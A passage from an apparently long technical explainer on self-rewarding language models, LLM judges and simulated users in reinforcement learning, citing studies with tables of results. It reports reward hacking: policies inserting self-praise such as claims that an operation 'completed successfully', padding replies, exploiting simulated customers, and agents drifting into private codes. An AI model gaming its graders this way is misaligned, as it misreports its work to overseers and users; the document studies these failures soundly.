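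Old rejected replies bring back the authorship problem, because knowing which policy wrote a reply can again help predict its label. Suppose 20% of the initial policy's replies open with flattery, and 40% of the current policy's do. If authorship alone decided the labels, the ideal policy at β = 1 would open with flattery 64% of the time, even if no grader gave flattery any weight. Wang and colleagues' model did slightly better than ordinary self-rewarding on tests of truthfulness, mathematics and programming, so the problem did no visible damage there, but those tests would not detect a change in manner.

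### Grading by an old preference

After training a model with DPO, a developer can grade its replies using the score implied by the DPO loss, s(y) = β log(π/π_ref), instead of prompting the model for a judgment. Chen, Liu and colleagues used this score to rank sixteen new replies per prompt in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024). They paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest, ran DPO again with the latest policy as the reference model, and repeated the process.

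The RLHF formula shows what such a loop can learn. If every round reached the ideal solution for this score, the next policy would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}$$

Each round would multiply the odds between two replies by the same factor as the round before, so the loop would reinforce the preferences in the original data, whether they were right or wrong. If the first DPO training raised the accurate reply's share from 30% to 54%, the next two rounds would raise it to 76% and then 90%. If the first training instead raised the soothing reply's share from 70% to 86%, the next two rounds would raise it to 95% and then 98%.

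Chen and colleagues departed from this ideal in two ways. Without a correction, the chosen replies were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so they added a length penalty to the score. They also mixed in some of the original preference pairs. These are the win rates, corrected for length, over three rounds:

| Model | Source of the grades | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
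|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | implied score | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | prompted self-grading | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Zephyr, 7B | implied score | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr, 7B | prompted self-grading | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |

Two rounds helped in every case, but most of the gain was gone after the third, and one model was worse than at the start. Chen and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop. They did not test this, and the drop could also come from shrinking differences between replies or from errors in the scores.

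### Does the judge improve with the policy?

A self-rewarded model can compare replies by prompted grading or by the implied score. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of self-rewarding with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In every round, the two methods gave different winners for about half of the pairs.

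That disagreement rate, one half, is what two coin flips would produce. If one method is right with probability a and the other with probability b, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). This equals one half only if a or b is one half, so at least one method would be guessing. Assuming independent errors is a simplification, but such frequent disagreement is hard to reconcile with a reliable judge.

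The disagreement was almost as high on pairs the model had just trained on. On those pairs, the implied score mostly reproduces the previous round's labels, so the new judge's labels contradicted about half of the old judge's. Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true: the old labels were poor, or the judge had not improved because nothing in the loop trained it to grade.

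*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to train the model to judge better. The model compares judgments as well as replies, and DPO then makes the preferred judgments more probable. Applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, the method improved both the replies and the agreement between the model's grades and those of people and GPT-4. It also needed a new length control to keep the replies from growing. The same model still judges the judgments, though, and nothing inside the loop checks its comparisons.

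Self-grades can also be worse than useless. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) took questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. They ranked the eight solutions to each question by the model's own quality comparisons, by those of a 30-billion-parameter model, by the model's certainty about each token, or at random. They then trained the model on the rankings and measured its accuracy on other questions. One training method, DPO, used only the top- and bottom-ranked solutions, and a second fitted the whole ranking.

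On school-level word problems, the model started with an accuracy of 67.8%:

| Source of the ranking | DPO | Whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| larger model | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| the model's certainty | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| chance | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| the model's own comparisons | 69.3% | 55.4% |

The model's rankings correlated at −0.2 with the larger model's, so it slightly tended to prefer solutions the larger model ranked lower. Random rankings also did harm under the second method, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 points lost, and the self-grades account for the other 9. DPO was less affected, perhaps because it ignores the middle of the ranking and penalises departures from the reference model.

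The same small model did better on long sums, where its rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with the larger model's. Training on the whole ranking doubled its accuracy from 10.6% to 21.2%, but plain fine-tuning on the correct solutions, without grades, reached 19.4%. A model that grades one kind of task acceptably may not do so on another. These results come from a very small model, and larger ones may grade better.

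### Replies written for the judge

A policy can exploit even a judge that grades ordinary replies correctly. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the starting policy and as a fixed judge. The policy predicted the next line in everyday conversations. The judge graded each prediction on how closely it matched the meaning of the line a person had actually written and how much of that line's information it included.

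The policy learned to raise its grades in ways that had little to do with the task, even though the judge had the right answer in front of it, which should make grading easier. The policy wrote very long lines, restated details of the conversation, asked needless questions and repeated recent turns word for word. It also put several possible answers in parentheses, presumably so that one of them would match. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, new ones appeared.

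The judge's grades rose throughout training, but the average log-probability that the policy gave to the lines people had written fell from −3.56 to −4.4. When the policy could write out its reasoning first, the grades rose further and the log-probability fell to −10.2. In a blind comparison, two people preferred the starting model's prediction to the real line in 36.5% of cases, and never preferred a prediction from either judge-trained model.

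*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a more direct trick. A language model graded each predicted output on five qualities, and the policy learned to praise itself inside the prediction. It inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The paper does not identify the judge as a copy of the policy, so the example shows a weakness of language-model judges in general. A support assistant could similarly learn to end every reply by assuring the user that it has fully resolved the problem.

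Self-preference, a judge's tendency to grade its own writing above equally good writing by others, does not require the policy to learn any trick. If the policy wrote both replies in a pair, a fixed bonus for its own work raises both grades equally and cancels out. The bonus matters when the replies have different authors, as in Wang and colleagues' method, where the current policy compares its replies with the initial policy's. A judge might also favour whichever of its own replies is more typical of it, which would bias the comparison even when it wrote both.

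None of these self-rewarding experiments isolates self-preference. Doing so would require replies by different authors that people consider equally good, and the grading test that Yuan and colleagues used contained only human replies. The indirect evidence is mixed. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-grading with a separate judge, a 13-billion-parameter judge gave clearly better policies, but a 6-billion-parameter one did about as well as self-grading, so independence alone evidently wasn't enough to improve the results.

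Chen and colleagues found a case where a model may have judged replies better because it had written them. On 500 pairs of replies written by the policy, the policy's implied score matched GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a reward model trained on 555,000 preference pairs. An outside judge is therefore not always better, though this comparison used GPT-4o's choices rather than human ratings.

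### The case that self-rewarding works

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical defence of these loops, explaining why models improve in them instead of degenerating. It proves that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. This result depends on defining the reward as the model's own log-probability for the reply, log π_t(y|x), which is a pure form of self-preference, rather than as a grade from a prompted judge.

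With this reward and the latest policy as the reference model, the RLHF formula gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round therefore sharpens the policy, as sampling at a lower temperature would, but over whole replies instead of single tokens. With β = 1, an accurate reply that starts at 30% probability, against 70% for a soothing one, falls to 16% after one round and 3% after two.

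Sharpening helps when the most probable reply is also the right one. Suppose a model answers a mathematics question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers. One round of sharpening raises its accuracy to 73%, and a second raises it to 98%. The model gives the right answer more often without learning any new mathematics. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards of this kind beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, where errors are often spread over many different answers.

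Their main theorem limits how often the final policy remains uncertain. Leaving out constants and logarithms, after T rounds with n pairs each,

$$F\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{cn})^{\,T-1}}}\right)$$

Here F is the share of prompts for which the final policy gives its own most probable reply a probability of at most 1 − δ. κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability it gives its most probable reply. The influence of κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but Fu and colleagues prove that if κ₀ is about as large as n, there are cases in which no one-round method of this kind is reliable.

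The theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and that β is very small, at most on the order of 1/√n. It also assumes that, in every round and for every prompt, the most probable reply has a probability of at least c and a log-probability at least γ higher than the runner-up's.

These conditions are hard to meet in dialogue. If a reply has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.003%, so c can be at most that. Even with γδ = 1, n has to exceed 1/c, or roughly 38,000, before the bound rules anything out. Long replies also tend to have close alternatives that differ by a word or two, which makes γ small and the required n far larger.

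Quality also plays no part in the theorem. A policy that promises a refund with 99% certainty satisfies it as well as one that explains the bank hold with the same certainty. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Their proof that the starting model's influence fades applies only to its lack of confidence. Its ranking of replies remains, because raising all probabilities to the same power never changes their order. In the ideal loop, the reply to which the starting model gave the highest probability therefore wins.

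Fu and colleagues describe this process as a theoretical safeguard against model collapse. It keeps the policy from becoming more and more uncertain, but the model ends up giving almost all its probability to one reply per prompt. If loss of variety counts as collapse, the process leads to collapse rather than preventing it.

Hiss and colleagues' results for certainty fit this pattern. They measured the average uncertainty per token instead of the log-probability of the whole solution, but rewarding either favors much the same thing. DPO with their measure raised the base model's accuracy on word problems from 67.8% to 71.2%. For the instruction-tuned version, which is normally more certain already, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.1%.

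Gandhi and colleagues also trained a model on log-probabilities, but used those of lines that people had written. Plain fine-tuning on these lines raised their average log-probability to −1.72. Rewarding the model for reasoning that made the lines more probable raised it to −1.24, and the two human raters then preferred the model's line to the real person's 49.75% of the time. Fu and colleagues' theory uses nearly the same measure, but in Gandhi and colleagues' training each conversation gave the model new information about how people talk.

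### What each safeguard adds from outside

Consistency checks can make better use of the information a model already has, though they add none from outside. Zhou and colleagues trained a model's two grading methods to agree, and used a pair of replies for DPO only when the two methods agreed on it. They also averaged the prompted grades over two wordings and both orders of the replies, which removes some preferences that come only from wording or order. The length-corrected win rate improved by 14%.

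Suppose both methods are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. They then agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If one method picks at random, the pairs they agree on are no more accurate than the other method alone. If both wrongly favour the false refund promise, it passes the check every time. Training the methods to agree also makes their errors less independent, so the check could become less informative as they agree more often.

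Mixing in old preference pairs adds outside judgments, but no new ones. Chen and colleagues' Zephyr model did best with an equal mix of old and new pairs, with its win rate peaking at 20.7%, compared with 18.9% for new pairs alone. Their Llama model did best with only 10% old pairs, peaking at 27.6% compared with 26.9%. The third-round drop happened even with these mixtures.

A separate judge adds what it learned elsewhere, so its value depends on how good it is. In Hiss and colleagues' experiment, DPO gained 7.7 points with the larger model's rankings, five times as much as with self-grading. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks their policy had learned worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. But because of the cost, they did not train against it, so the policy could not have learned to exploit weaknesses specific to that judge.

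A rubric, or list of written criteria, gives the judge its writers' idea of a good reply. The judge still decides whether a reply meets the criteria, and vague criteria leave much to its judgment. To earn the fifth point in Yuan and colleagues' prompt, a reply must be engaging and reflect expert knowledge, which a confident false promise might appear to do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a narrower rubric. Where only one output is correct, the judge must check for an exact match, so self-praise there does not raise the score. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also removes the policy's reasoning before grading, so that praise in the reasoning cannot affect the judge.

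Rule-based checks add a score that persuasive wording can't change. For part of the data, the same developers had a program test the prediction and award either 0 or 25 points, while the judge's grades ran from 5 to 25. They combined the judge's grade and the program's score at a ratio of nine to one. If that means weights of 0.9 and 0.1, failing the test lowers the combined score by 2.5 points, while a phrase that raises the judge's grade by 3 points adds 2.7. The test therefore limits this kind of cheating, but cheating can still raise the combined score, and the test has no effect on praise that leaves the tested part correct.

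The support assistant's developer could give the check against the refund ledger more weight, or reject any reply that fails it. But the ledger doesn't show whether a reply explains the bank hold clearly, so the developer still needs a person or a model to grade that.

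## What goes wrong when the other speaker is also a model?

Developers can grade one of the policy's replies by checking it against the refund ledger, but training on whole conversations also requires the customer's messages. People are too slow and expensive to write as many as training needs, so developers use a language model to play the customer. The policy then learns from whatever that model asks, accepts or reveals, though a real customer might behave differently.

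In self-play, copies of one model, or models that train together, play both sides of a conversation. An early problem with this method appeared in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained two agents to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own values for the items, hidden from the other. The agents first learned from human negotiations, then practised against each other to win more points. When both agents kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one agent and trained only the other.

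### How two learners arrive at a private code

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studies this drift in a simpler game. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick the scene the speaker meant. Both get a reward of 1 if the listener is right and −1 if not. The speaker usually starts as a captioning model trained on captions written by people.

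The researchers found three kinds of drift, including structural and semantic drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. For example, one speaker described a camping scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. In semantic drift, words change their meaning. For example, another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" to mean the ground.

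Pragmatic drift is harder to notice because the message can be fluent and true. In one round the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which fitted both pictures. A person had to guess, but the listener that had trained with this speaker picked the right one. The two models might have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or even for a difference in pixel brightness.

The reward does nothing to prevent such a code. Let s(m|o) be the probability that the speaker sends message m for picture o, and ℓ(o|m) the probability that the listener then picks o. The chance of success is

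$$P(\text{success}\mid o)=\sum_m s(m\mid o)\,\ell(o\mid m)$$

If the speaker and the listener both swap "tree" and "ground" everywhere, they win exactly as often as a pair that uses the words as English speakers do, because the sum contains the same terms in a different order.

A code can start by accident. If the speaker happens to write "Mike has a hat" slightly more often when the target is the brighter picture, the listener wins more often by choosing the brighter picture whenever it receives that sentence. This rewards the speaker for using the sentence more consistently. Similarly, a support assistant and a simulated customer that both learn from closed tickets could come to treat "Noted" as a full explanation of a bank hold.

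Lazaridou and colleagues tested each speaker with 400 human judgments on pairs of similar pictures. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Speaker | Success with the listener trained alongside it | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| captioning model, no training on the game | 77% | 78% |
| game only, no human captions | 98% | 50% |
| captioning model, then game | 82% | 62% |
| the same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
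| captions and game together | 94% | 71% |
| reranking, simpler version | 92% | 81% |
| reranking with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that did best with its partner model was useless to people. Whenever the game reward could change how a speaker wrote, people understood that speaker less well than the captioning model that had never played the game. The KL penalty recovered less than half of the lost comprehension.

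In reranking, the captioning model stays unchanged and writes 20 captions, and a small second model that learns from the game picks one. In the version that worked best with people, the second model estimates which picture a listener would choose after reading each caption. The grammar stays intact, but the speaker can only say something useful if one of the 20 captions is useful.

A speaker and listener can develop a code even when the speaker only chooses between good captions. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions people wrote for the target picture, so every message was fluent and accurate. When the model that chose the caption was the only part of the speaker that learned, human listeners succeeded 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When the image-processing parts of both agents also learned, the trained listener's success rate rose to 96% and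 the human listeners' fell to 88%.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried freezing the listener, the precaution used in the negotiation experiment. A frozen listener can't adapt to a speaker's accidental uses of words, so it can't help turn them into a convention. They trained the listener on well-chosen human captions, froze it, and retrained four speakers against it. Success with human listeners rose for three speakers, for example from 69% to 75% for the one with a KL penalty. It fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker trained on captions and the game together.

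### Passing the language through a student

Freezing one side also limits how well the pair can do. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let both sides learn but repeatedly pass the speaker's language on to a student. The method starts from a speaker and a listener that have learned from human data. These are the students, and each round has six steps:

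1. Copy both students to make a teacher speaker and a teacher listener.
2. Train the teachers together on the task, which makes them better at it but also lets their language drift.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages, always taking the most probable next word.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages for a limited number of steps.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener on the task, so that it adapts to the new messages.
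6. Discard the teachers and start again from the students.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as one generation learns them from another. A student with little time learns regular patterns first and tends to miss private conventions that cover only a few cases.

Lu and colleagues tested this with a translation game. One agent translates French captions into English, another translates the English into German, and the reward depends only on the German. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. At the start, the German scored 15.7 and the English 29.4.

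Ordinary training on the game raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Freezing the first agent also preserved the English score, but raised the German score by only 5.3 points.

The main alternative interleaved human data by adding a loss on the original human translations to every training step. With a weight of 0.1 on that loss, the German improved by 11.8 points and the English deteriorated. A weight of 5 preserved the English slightly better than seeded iterated learning did, but left the German 3.6 points lower. A weight of 1 came closest to doing well on both languages, with the German only 0.9 points lower. In the picture game, increasing the weight on human captions tenfold did not help, and success with people went from 71% to 69%.

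The limited imitation seems to remove the drift. In most rounds, a separate English language model gave the student's messages a higher probability than the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the procedure early and continued with ordinary game training, the quality of the English soon fell.

Seeded iterated learning also trains a model on model output, and step 3 uses the setting that removes rare wording fastest. Lu and colleagues still saw drift on rare words, both with their method and with interleaved human data. They relied on automatic scores, and nobody tested whether people understood the English better, so the evidence from human listeners favours reranking and a frozen partner.

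### Practising with one predictable customer

Developers today usually freeze the simulated user when they train an assistant, so the two models can't learn a private code together. The assistant can still learn the habits of that simulator. The counsellor in Baldo and colleagues' experiment kept several of its own bad habits when it practised whole conversations with a simulated patient.

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test with an agent that changes database records to help customers of, for example, a travel office. The reward depends on how close the database comes to the correct final state, so the agent can't earn it by sounding convincing, as it could with an LLM judge. But the agent can still find ways to make the simulated customer more helpful than a real one.

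The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer both times. They sampled the customer's messages at a temperature of 0.1 in one run, which made them highly predictable, and at 1.0 in the other. The Qwen model trained with the predictable customer learned faster and reached higher rewards, so a developer who looked only at the training curves would have chosen it.

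They then tested both agents on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On the retail tasks, the agent from the predictable run peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then declined sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same agent scored well throughout. The agent from the varied run had earned lower rewards in training, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

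Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking, and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the agent had become worse at handling any other way of talking. Either way, the developer needs a second simulator to see the problem. GPT-4.1 is also a model, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would do with people. Raising the temperature is a crude remedy because it varies one model's messages without making them more like a customer's. The researchers suggest using several different models and adding interruptions and other imperfect behaviour.

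### How a simulator's errors add up

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, calculate how much a simulator's errors can matter. At a given point in a conversation, δ is the sum, over all possible next user messages, of the absolute difference between the simulator's probability and a real user's. If half of real customers would accept a false promise of a refund and half would object, but the simulator accepts 60% of the time and objects 40% of the time, δ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

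Each turn can push the simulated conversations further from the real ones by at most δ, so after t turns the two distributions differ by at most tδ. If every turn earns a reward of at most R in size, adding up the differences over H turns gives

$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\;\le\;R\,\delta\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

where J is the policy's expected total reward with real or simulated users. Over five turns the limit is 15Rδ, and over ten it is 55Rδ. This is a worst case. When the reward comes only at the end, as in the researchers' own experiments, the same argument gives a limit that grows in proportion to H rather than to its square.

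The proposed remedy is calibration, which here means fine-tuning the simulator on real users' turns before the policy trains with it. Without it, the researchers' simulators often accepted wrong answers or gave away the right one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two tasks, editing a document with a user and tutoring a student in mathematics:

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
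|---|---|---|
| none | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| replies to fixed past conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| live conversations, prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| live conversations, calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the model worse at editing than it was before. The same simulator improved the model's mathematics, perhaps because a final answer is right or wrong regardless of what the simulated student accepts. Training with the calibrated simulator gave the best results on both tasks, but in editing its lead over training on fixed past conversations was smaller than the variation between runs.

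Wang and colleagues used conversations from a simulator with 235 billion parameters for calibration, despite the emphasis on human behaviour. The table therefore shows that a small simulator can usefully copy a larger one, but not whether either resembles people.

### A test with 283 people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used real users' turns to train a user simulator and tested the resulting assistants on real users. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, changing only the simulator. In the simplest condition, the simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user with a certain goal. In another, they first fine-tuned that model on users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Conversations lasted up to five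 turns, and two judge models that could see the user's goal scored each conversation as a whole.

The researchers then paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. These are the judges' average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
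| fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing simulator. A gap of about ten points appears only when the simulated user behaves more like the people in WildChat, who leave things out and write ambiguously. In a similar comparison, which used a role-playing simulator that opened with real users' first messages, the gap also widened as the conversation went on.

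For the human test, the researchers randomly assigned each of 283 participants a kind of writing, such as a blog post or a personal statement. The participants picked a topic from a list and worked on it for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better one. The assistant trained with role-play won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, so these users saw almost no benefit from its apparent improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the role-play one, with both 95% confidence intervals above 50%.

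This is the best evidence that a simulator's realism matters to people, though it covers only writing tasks and a very small assistant. The benefit may also be limited to open-ended work. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did much better at creative writing and editing than the one trained with the role-play simulator, but not measurably better at mathematics or programming.

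Making role-play more realistic without fine-tuning the simulator recovered part of the difference. On the same benchmark, the assistant trained with plain role-play beat the untrained one in 55% of comparisons. Starting each conversation with a real user's first message raised that to 60%, and giving the simulator varied personalities brought it to 61%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68%. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator did not help, but a 32-billion-parameter version of the fine-tuned simulator brought the win rate to 75%. Evidently, a more capable model writes better messages but doesn't write more like a user unless it has users' messages to learn from.

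Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator has to stay realistic while the assistant changes. The people in WildChat were replying to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If training leads an assistant to respond in a new way, the simulator has no data on how people react to it. Reward models have the same problem with distribution drift.

### Learning from what users leave unsaid

*MIMESIS* takes calibration further. Its developers at Meta fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the user's side of human conversations. They also drew up a list of 13 realistic behaviours, such as keeping a requirement to oneself, changing the request bit by bit, or not answering a clarifying question. The list came from a dataset in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the answer. They then trained the simulator in customer-support scenarios, rewarding it for showing these behaviours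 naturally and at a plausible moment.

The researchers also measured how much easier or harder ordinary simulators make a task than real people do. The same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of the customer-service tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, when real people played the customer. When three of the strongest commercial models played the customer, it completed between 82.4% and 84.4%. Two small models without special training made the tasks too hard, and the agent completed around 48%. With simulators built for the purpose, including *MIMESIS*, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people.

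To see whether this helps in training, the developers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with *MIMESIS*, using the same reinforcement learning method. They tested both in eight environments, three of which were not used in training, with nine other models playing the user. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.1 on average, and the one trained with *MIMESIS* scored 29.5. The *MIMESIS*-trained agent did better with all nine models, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

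The *MIMESIS* agent gained an average of 3.4 points with the four test users that were simulators built for research, the same as with the five that were general-purpose models. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend on similarities between the research simulators and *MIMESIS*. No people took part, so the comparison shows only that the agent performs better with unfamiliar simulators. Suh and colleagues found that such tests agreed with their human results, so a benefit for real users is plausible.

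The reports of users' thoughts can also help train the agent. *MIMESIS* writes out a private thought before each message, and a coaching model turns the thought and the message into a short note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives extra weight to the words in the agent's reply that become more probable when the note is included. This raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1. The agent never sees the notes after training, but the thoughts come from the simulator, so a mistake about what users want would carry over into the coaching.

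### Simulated users who say less

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every User Says It All* that training with simulated customers who leave out details, as real customers often do, does not necessarily help. They split each message from a cooperative simulated user into sentences and replaced each sentence, with a probability of 20% or 40%, with a marker meaning "inaudible". The user's goal and knowledge stayed the same. The simulator's conversation history still contained its full message, so it was like a customer who believes she has been clear.

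These are the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent on two benchmarks. The second, ToolWOZ, consists of booking tasks.

| Benchmark | Training user | Test with full messages | Test with 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | full messages | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| τ²-bench | 40% removed | 47.1% | 39.2% |
| ToolWOZ | full messages | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| ToolWOZ | 40% removed | 85.9% | 74.8% |

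Agents scored roughly 8 to 13 points lower when sentences were missing, and training with missing sentences recovered none of that loss. On τ²-bench, this training also made the agent worse with customers who said everything. Mixing different amounts of missing text, or increasing the amount gradually, gave no improvement larger than the variation between runs.

A prompt that warned agents about incomplete messages made them ask five times as often after a gap, but their success rate hardly changed. When the researchers restarted conversations from the point where something had gone missing, a single well-timed question recovered far more than a question after every gap. The agents apparently couldn't tell which gaps mattered, and they often flagged details they already had as missing.

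Part of the difficulty is that standard training gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a turn that asks for a missing date is rewarded as much as one that repeats a failed search. Bao and colleagues had the agent write a hidden note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is missing and how the agent is trying to get it. They then compared turns from different conversations whose notes described the same situation, and gave extra credit to those that led to better results.

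With 40% of sentences missing in both training and testing, the new method raised a 2-billion-parameter agent's success on ToolWOZ from 72.0% to 76.8%. Unlike standard training, the new method started with a short round of fine-tuning, but another method with the same start did much worse. An agent trained on full messages with the new method served the less informative users at least as well as one trained with those users in the standard way, so how the developer assigned credit mattered more here than how little the users said.

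The negative result doesn't contradict *MIMESIS* or Suh and colleagues, because deleting sentences at random makes a simulated user less informative without making her more realistic. A real customer leaves out what seems obvious to her and reacts when the answer misses the point. All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the results can't show how much information real customers leave out.

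### The patient who recovers in one turn

A simulator may also start in its role and lose it during the conversation, which is called persona drift. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few sympathetic words, and simulated school students who suddenly reason like researchers. One cause may be that developers trained the underlying model to be helpful and upbeat, which conflicts with playing someone who is neither.

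A policy can exploit persona drift in its simulated partner. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a teaching model could easily persuade a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. This raised the teacher's score without making it better at teaching the student it was given. A support assistant that practises with an easily soothed customer could similarly learn that an apology is enough to resolve a double charge.

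The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to measure consistency in three ways. The model checked each line against the persona's description, checked it against the speaker's earlier lines, and judged whether questions about the persona would still get the same answers. It agreed with human annotators in nearly 80% of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in about 70%.

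They then reversed the usual set-up by training the simulated user and keeping its conversation partner fixed. The reward at each turn measured how well the new line matched the persona. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the average match by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 37.6% for simulated patients and 20.6% for simulated students, and the match stayed high in longer conversations. Plain fine-tuning improved consistency less. The main result used the same kind of measurement as the reward, which could overstate the improvement, but human ratings of ten conversations also favored the method.

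A perfectly consistent persona can be unrealistic, because people change their minds. A patient may have good reason to feel better after a helpful conversation, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can penalise such changes. If the support assistant explains the bank hold well, the simulated customer should calm down. A simulated customer that stays angry to match its description would teach the assistant that good explanations don't work.

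### One model in every role

Researchers have also returned to self-play. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model play every participant in a conversation and learn from all the roles at once. Most of the conversations had two participants with opposing goals, such as a buyer and a seller who disagree about a price. At the end of each conversation, GPT-5 scored each participant on reaching its goal, being believable and several other qualities.

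In 100 test conversations with the original model, the trained model scored higher on the qualities it had been rewarded for. The gain was larger on others that were not rewarded, such as seeking a compromise. GPT-5 was the judge in both training and testing, so its biases may account for some of the improvement.

Because the same weights write and interpret every message, a model talking to itself could in principle develop a private code even faster than two separate agents. An outside judge that reads the conversation probably discourages this, since an unintelligible exchange would score badly for believability, but it doesn't discourage tricks that raise its scores. Jiang and colleagues call reward hacking a core difficulty of the method, so they filter individual turns for quality.

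### Copies of one model in free conversation

Conversations between copies of a model can drift without any training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes connecting two instances of a model and giving them only an open-ended instruction, such as that they had complete freedom. The weights stayed fixed, so this shows how a finished model behaves rather than what self-play training does.

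In 90–100% of these conversations, the two instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and their language became increasingly spiritual and abstract. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and writes that it emerged without intentional training for such behaviour.

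Even when automated tests gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns. Anthropic did not establish the cause. One possible explanation is that the model tends to answer warmth with slightly more warmth. A person would usually change the subject at some point, but another copy has the same tendency, so each reply prompts a warmer one.

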